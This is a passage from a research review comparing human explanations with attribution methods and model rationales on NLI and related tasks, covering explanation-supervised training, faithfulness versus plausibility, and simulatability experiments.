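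| Parameters (millions) | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI overlap | CoS-e accuracy | CoS-e overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.920 | 0.282 | 0.331 | 0.233 |
| 44 | 0.922 | 0.259 | 0.336 | 0.231 |
| 86 | 0.931 | 0.254 | 0.359 | 0.235 |
| 304 | 0.932 | 0.256 | 0.378 | 0.230 |

On CoS-e, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers and human highlights, the overlap is flat across model sizes. On e-SNLI the smallest model scored highest, as Prasad and colleagues would predict, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.017, so the drop from 0.282 to 0.256 could easily be noise. The two largest models, nearest in size to a base and a large BERT, differ by only 0.002.

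Heyen and colleagues take the flat overlap as a sign that LIME's explanations drift away from what larger models compute, but this assumes that a more accurate model must reason more like a person. The overlap would also be flat if size had no effect on which words a model uses. When they deleted the words LIME ranked highest, the largest model's confidence fell more than the smallest model's on all three datasets they tried (by 0.778 against 0.726 on e-SNLI, for instance), which is evidence against such a drift.

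The most relevant results on accuracy come from *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, by Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and followed them over ten passes through the training data. At each stage they scored the words by multiplying the gradient by the input, then picked the highest-scoring words, as many as the human annotator had marked. They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of picked words that the annotator had marked with the share of marked words that were picked.

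Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on e-SNLI was close to chance, at 31% to 38%. As accuracy rose, their match with human explanations also rose, from 35 to 46 for Llama-2 and from 45 to 49 for Llama-3, compared with 27 for randomly chosen words. The correlation between accuracy and the match over the ten passes was as high as 0.98 on e-SNLI and between 0.70 and 0.97 on FEVER. It was weaker on a set of medical biographies, where the models were accurate before fine-tuning and had little room to improve.

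The correlation of 0.98 that Fayyaz and colleagues found is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Prasad and colleagues found. Fayyaz and colleagues tracked individual models during training, and any two quantities that both rise over ten training passes will be strongly correlated. Prasad and colleagues compared finished models with each other. Their bag-of-words model, which was barely better than guessing and had almost no alignment, fits what Fayyaz and colleagues saw before fine-tuning. A model probably has to learn a task before it responds to the words people consider relevant, but further gains in accuracy may not increase its alignment with people.

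When Fayyaz and colleagues instead asked the models to name the important words, the pattern on e-SNLI reversed. Llama-3's match with human highlights fell from 43 to 30 during fine-tuning, and this match had a correlation of −0.90 with accuracy. So the words a model is sensitive to can become more like human highlights even as the words it names as important become less like them.

Neither study replicates the work of Prasad and colleagues. Both used highlights that justify a correct label, while ANLI workers were explaining a model's error. ΔA covers only wrong answers, but Heyen and colleagues' e-SNLI models were right about 92% of the time, and Fayyaz and colleagues included both right and wrong answers. This difference could matter a lot, because a model may well have used the words that make the label correct when it is right, and may have missed them when it is wrong. LIME and gradient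 times input can also rank words quite differently from IG. Neither study subtracts a baseline computed from explanations of other examples, so their levels of agreement are not comparable with ΔA, even where the trends are.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten larger open models on movie reviews and e-SNLI. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labeled a text, then edited it as little as possible to try to change the label it had given. The researchers measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. This share rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78). On e-SNLI, it rose from 0.26 in the smallest Llama model to 0.51 in the largest, and from 0.34 to 0.50 in Qwen.

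The measure here is quite different from the one used in 2021, so this result may not contradict the earlier finding, though it looks like the opposite. An edit partly reflects a model's skill at changing an answer when asked. The smallest Llama model flipped its own e-SNLI label only about 20% of the time, against 89% for the largest, so many of the small models' edits failed. Most of the gain in Qwen also came at the smaller sizes. With the plainest prompt, the share on e-SNLI was 0.32 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.50 at 7 billion and 0.49 at 72 billion.

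Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the important words before editing them. This prompt produced the highest agreement with human evidence in 15 of 20 settings but often made the edits less likely to flip the label.

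## Using human explanations to train and to judge models

In explanation-based supervision, a model learns from human explanations as well as from labels, often through a penalty for relying on words that people did not name. Prasad and colleagues found low alignment between human explanations and models, so the explanations evidently contain something the models do not use. Training a model to use it wouldn't necessarily improve the model, because the model may reach the right answer from other words, and people may leave out words that it needs.

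Training on ANLI reasons could also reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose a worker writes that the system answered "contradiction" because of the word "nobody", which is common in SNLI contradictions. The hard oracle marks "nobody" as important, so a training method that rewards reliance on every marked word would strengthen the shortcut behind the error. More reliance might help in the "laid waste" example, where the worker thought the system had not recognized the phrase. Anyone training on ANLI reasons would have to separate by hand the words the model should rely on more from those it should rely on less. e-SNLI is safer because its explanations only justify the correct label.

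### Training BERT's attention on e-SNLI

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on about 550,000 e-SNLI pairs. They turned each explanation into a mask of ones and zeros, much like the hard oracle. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the mask marks "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog".

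BERT puts a marker token at the start of the input and predicts the label from it. In each layer, 12 attention heads set how much information this token takes from every token in the input, and each head's weights add up to 1. Stacey and colleagues divided the mask by the number of marked tokens, so that it adds up to 1 as well, and penalized the difference between the two:

$$L = L_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{h,i} - d_i\right)^2$$

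Here L_NLI is the ordinary loss for predicting the label, a_{h,i} is the weight that head h gives to token i, and d_i is the target weight from the mask. H is the number of supervised heads, n is the number of tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (1 for BERT). In the dog example, the four marked tokens each have a target of 0.25. If a head gives each of them 0.1 and puts the other 0.6 on a full stop, its penalty is 4 × 0.15² + 0.6² = 0.45. The penalty is zero when the head gives each marked token 0.25.

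The best results came from supervising only three heads in the last layer, and from averaging this mask with one made from the words that e-SNLI annotators had highlighted. At test time the model sees only the premise and the hypothesis. These are the average accuracies over 25 random seeds:

| Test set | BERT (%) | BERT with explanations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
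| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model without access to the premise got wrong. The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are small but reliable. The HANS gain is the largest, but it is no longer significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets. On ANLI both models score below the 33% expected from guessing, so we can learn little about the method from that row.

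The gain was also smaller for a better model, DeBERTa, whose accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points, from 92.59% to 92.69%. The explanations removed about 4% of BERT's errors and little more than 1% of DeBERTa's. If models with low alignment had more to learn from explanations, DeBERTa might have gained more than BERT, but two models are too few to tell.

Any penalty on attention might help by keeping a model from overfitting its training data. To test this, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the masks within each premise and each hypothesis. Accuracy then fell below ordinary BERT's, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, so BERT did learn something from the particular words the masks marked.

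However, the model may not have learned much from which particular words the annotator chose. Shuffling moves marks from content words to stop words and punctuation. With three supervised heads, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. A general preference for content words could explain part of the gain. The random baseline in ΔA has the same weakness, and marking other content words from the same pair would address it in both cases.

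Stacey and colleagues also supervised attention and did not measure IG. Their result shows that explanations can improve a model slightly, but it does not show that importance alignment increased too.

### When random explanations work as well

In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, researchers had raised accuracy by training models to rely on the image regions that people marked as important. But according to Ying, Hase and Bansal's *VISFIS* (2022), Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy still rose when the regions were random. These earlier models may therefore have learned nothing from the human annotations.

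Ying and colleagues answered with a method that uses the annotations in four ways. It trains the model to match them on which regions matter, to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain when it has only unmarked regions, and to give unmarked regions little importance. They tested it on questions whose answers were distributed differently from those in training. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, but with random regions in place of the marked ones, it fell to 33.3%. These marked regions come from the program that drew the scenes, so they are cleaner than human annotations. On VQA-HAT, where people marked the regions, accuracy rose only from 28.8% to 31.2%, compared with 27.5% for random regions.

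The gain did not come from closer overall agreement between the model's importance scores and the annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, their average rank correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.23 under the full method. Training for agreement alone raised the correlation to 0.37, but accuracy reached only 41.6%.

Ying and colleagues then grouped about four million individual predictions by how well each explanation did on removal tests of faithfulness. In the most faithful group, the model was correct about 90% of the time when its explanation agreed best with the annotation, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. In the least faithful group, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. If IG is unreliable on transformers, it could therefore hide a real relationship behind the near-zero correlations between accuracy and ΔA. The comparison is loose, though, because ΔA covers only wrong answers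 and the correlations were calculated across whole models.

### Results across tasks and models

Human explanations seem to help most on data unlike the training set. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, using three ways of measuring word importance and six ways of penalizing disagreement with people. They report no significant gain on test data from the same dataset as the training data, although the best score on e-SNLI rose from 76.2 to 79.1, more than the variation between seeds. On MultiNLI, which the model was not trained on, the best score rose from 46.2 to 55.3.

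That best result used gradient times input as the importance measure. MultiNLI scores ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 with attention weights, and from 40.9 to 47.0 with a separate network trained to predict the important words, so some versions did worse than training without explanations. Each figure is an average over only three seeds, and the baseline varied by more than four points between seeds.

Joshi and colleagues also tested models on variants of NLI examples with small changes in meaning. The method that did best on MultiNLI raised accuracy on these variants from 43.7% to 52.8%. But the share of cases in which the model got the original and all its variants right stayed at about 16%. A model that had learned to compare premise and hypothesis as people do should have improved on that measure too.

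For film reviews, they replaced the annotators' explanations with a ready-made list of sentiment words and marked the ones that appeared in each review. With gradient times input and the best-performing penalty, accuracy on an unseen set of long reviews was 95.8% with the list, 95.5% with individual explanations, and 89.8% with neither. On these reviews, the annotators' judgments about individual texts added nothing to a general list of words that matter. But the list did worse on some artificial tests of specific skills.

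Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested attention supervision more widely, using four models of 110 to 160 million parameters and six datasets divided into 14 tasks. Each dataset came with rationales, the input words marked as the reason for a label. Average scores improved on 8 of the 14 tasks for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia, and 6 each for BERT and GPT-Neo. Across the 56 combinations of model and task, 10 improvements held up when Kamp and colleagues resampled their three training runs: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

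Training on rationales helped most clearly in recognizing arguments about topics absent from the training data, where BERT's score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models did not reliably improve on the unfamiliar topics. Kamp and colleagues had expected rationales to help more when the marked words alone were enough for the model's prediction, but whether they were enough did not predict where training worked. Researchers therefore still have no good way to tell in advance whether a set of explanations is worth training on.

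### Training language models on written reasoning

Work on larger language models mostly replaces marked words with written reasoning, usually from another model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without reasoning written by GPT-3.5 before each answer. Adding the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. The reasoning helped more on tasks where the model did worse after training on answers alone.

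Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar problem in Chinese language tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 88.5% after training on labels alone. Training it to write reasoning before the label lowered the average to 80.0%, and training it to write reasoning after the label lowered it to 84.4%.

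Shi and colleagues blame the loss function. It averages over all the words the model has to produce, so a long explanation outweighs a label of one or two words. When they calculated the losses for labels and explanations separately and then added them, accuracy rose to 88.8%, slightly above training on labels alone. The gain was larger for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 73.4% to 77.0%. On tasks absent from training, this method also beat training on labels alone at every size they tested, by as much as 14 points for the smallest model and usually by less than one point for the 7-billion-parameter model.

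Models wrote the reasoning in both studies, so neither directly measures the value of human explanations. The studies do suggest that even a good explanation can hurt performance if learning to produce it takes training away from predicting the label. For tasks like NLI, explanations now seem to help generalization modestly, and only with the right loss function. The case for them is much stronger in mathematics.

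### Why people and attributions disagree

Researchers also use human explanations to judge attribution methods, assuming that a good method marks the words people mark. But when the marked words differ, the cause may be the model, the method or the person. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give examples of all three, using removal tests in place of attribution scores. Their sufficiency score is near 1 if the marked words alone preserve the model's confidence, and near 0 if the confidence drops sharply.

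In one example, the model had to check whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's rationale was incomplete because it left out the album's title, and it had a sufficiency of 0.005.

In another example, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is all a person needs, yet the sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's not having learned the rule that people would apply.

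The test itself can also mislead. The annotator looking for personal attacks marked nothing in a harmless Wikipedia comment, and this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. The model answers "no attack" even when the input is blank, so the high score did not depend on the comment. Attribution methods can fail too, as IG did when it missed the planted tokens that decided BERT's answers.

Carton and colleagues also found a pattern that resembles the effect of model size on ΔA. On five of six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler and less accurate. But when the researchers removed the marked words, RoBERTa's confidence fell more than that of the simpler models. The marked words therefore mattered less to RoBERTa by one test and more by the other, so the size effect in ΔA may also depend on how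 one measures importance.

Agreement with human explanations measures how plausible an explanation is and cannot show that it is faithful. Choosing a method by this agreement can favor a less faithful one. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful method will mark the shortcut and score badly against human rationales, while a method that always marks sensible content words will score well.

Agreement and faithfulness can also move in opposite directions. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, had two language models label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, copy out the words that served as evidence, and write an explanation in either the language of the text or English. The tasks were NLI, fact-checking and detecting hate speech, which gave 24 combinations of task, language and model.

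Asking for explanations in English changed accuracy by less than one point. It brought the copied words closer to human rationales in 16 of the 24 combinations, but in all 24, masking those words became less likely to change the model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on NLI in Hindi, agreement with human rationales rose from 0.42 to 0.47, while the share of answers changed by masking fell from 72% to 46%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English explanations are summaries for the reader and a poor record of the decision.

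However, keeping only the copied words preserved the answer more often in all 24 combinations, which researchers normally count as a sign of faithfulness. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the two changes together as a sign of after-the-fact justification, but the texts may have contained other words that supported the same answer. Either way, better agreement with people did not mean that the model depended more on the words it cited.

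### Testing whether an explanation helps prediction

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. This doesn't require a human rationale as a standard, but people's expectations can distort the results. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits prior beliefs rather than by its logic. For example, people reject a valid argument more often when its conclusion is "no birds can fly" than when it is "no cats can fly". If a model is usually right, participants can predict its answers well by answering the questions themselves and ignoring the explanations.

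In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) controlled for this with a deliberately bad model. They trained one version of BERT to answer questions about a passage, and another to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurred. The 123 participants selected the answer they thought the model had given, then saw its actual answer. Some saw the ten words with the highest scores from IG or from the plain gradient, and others saw no explanation. The table gives the share of correct predictions after each participant's first 15 examples. Distractors are added sentences that mislead models but not people.

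| Model and passages | No explanation | IG | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Good model, with distractors | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Bad model, ordinary | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Bad model, with distractors | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

A test with only the good model would have favored IG, but the plain gradient was more useful for the bad one. Without explanations, participants tested on the bad model with ordinary passages chose the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. ANLI workers may also have found it hard to set aside their own solution, since many of their reasons argue for the correct label.

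In a second experiment, participants saw explanations from two models and had to choose the better one. With the good and bad models, they were right 95% of the time with IG and 89% with the plain gradient. When the weaker model was a reasonable one that scored about 20 points lower, accuracy with IG dropped to 52%, barely above chance, while accuracy with the plain gradient was still 85%. About half the comments on IG in that comparison were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether IG was still the more faithful method, in which case an engineer might have made better use of it.

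The prediction task has a weakness of its own. The highlighted words often include the model's answer, so a participant can find the answer among them without learning how the model works. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, largely avoided this by asking for a prediction about a different question. Their predictor was GPT-5-mini, not a person. It saw a passage, a question and a model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to a second question about the passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, explanations changed the share of exact matches by these amounts, in percentage points:

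| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The word and the sentence came from an attribution method that alters parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. The most important word was almost no help. González and colleagues had found highlighted words very helpful, but their participants saw ten words and had to predict the answer those words explained, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The result also suggests that a word-level explanation can be accurate and still convey little about what the model will do next. ΔA compares people and models only at the word level.

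Llama's reasoning before answering helped the predictor most, but largely because it contained information about the passage. When the predictor used that reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. So only about a quarter of the gain seems specific to Llama. Hong and Roth also caution that a language model may not use explanations as people do.

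A prediction test would suit the ANLI reasons better than a correlation of word scores. To test the worker's theory that the system could not tell "some" from "all", researchers could swap the two words in new examples and see whether the model's answer changes. ΔA can't test this theory, because a model that treats "some" and "all" alike may still be highly sensitive to both.
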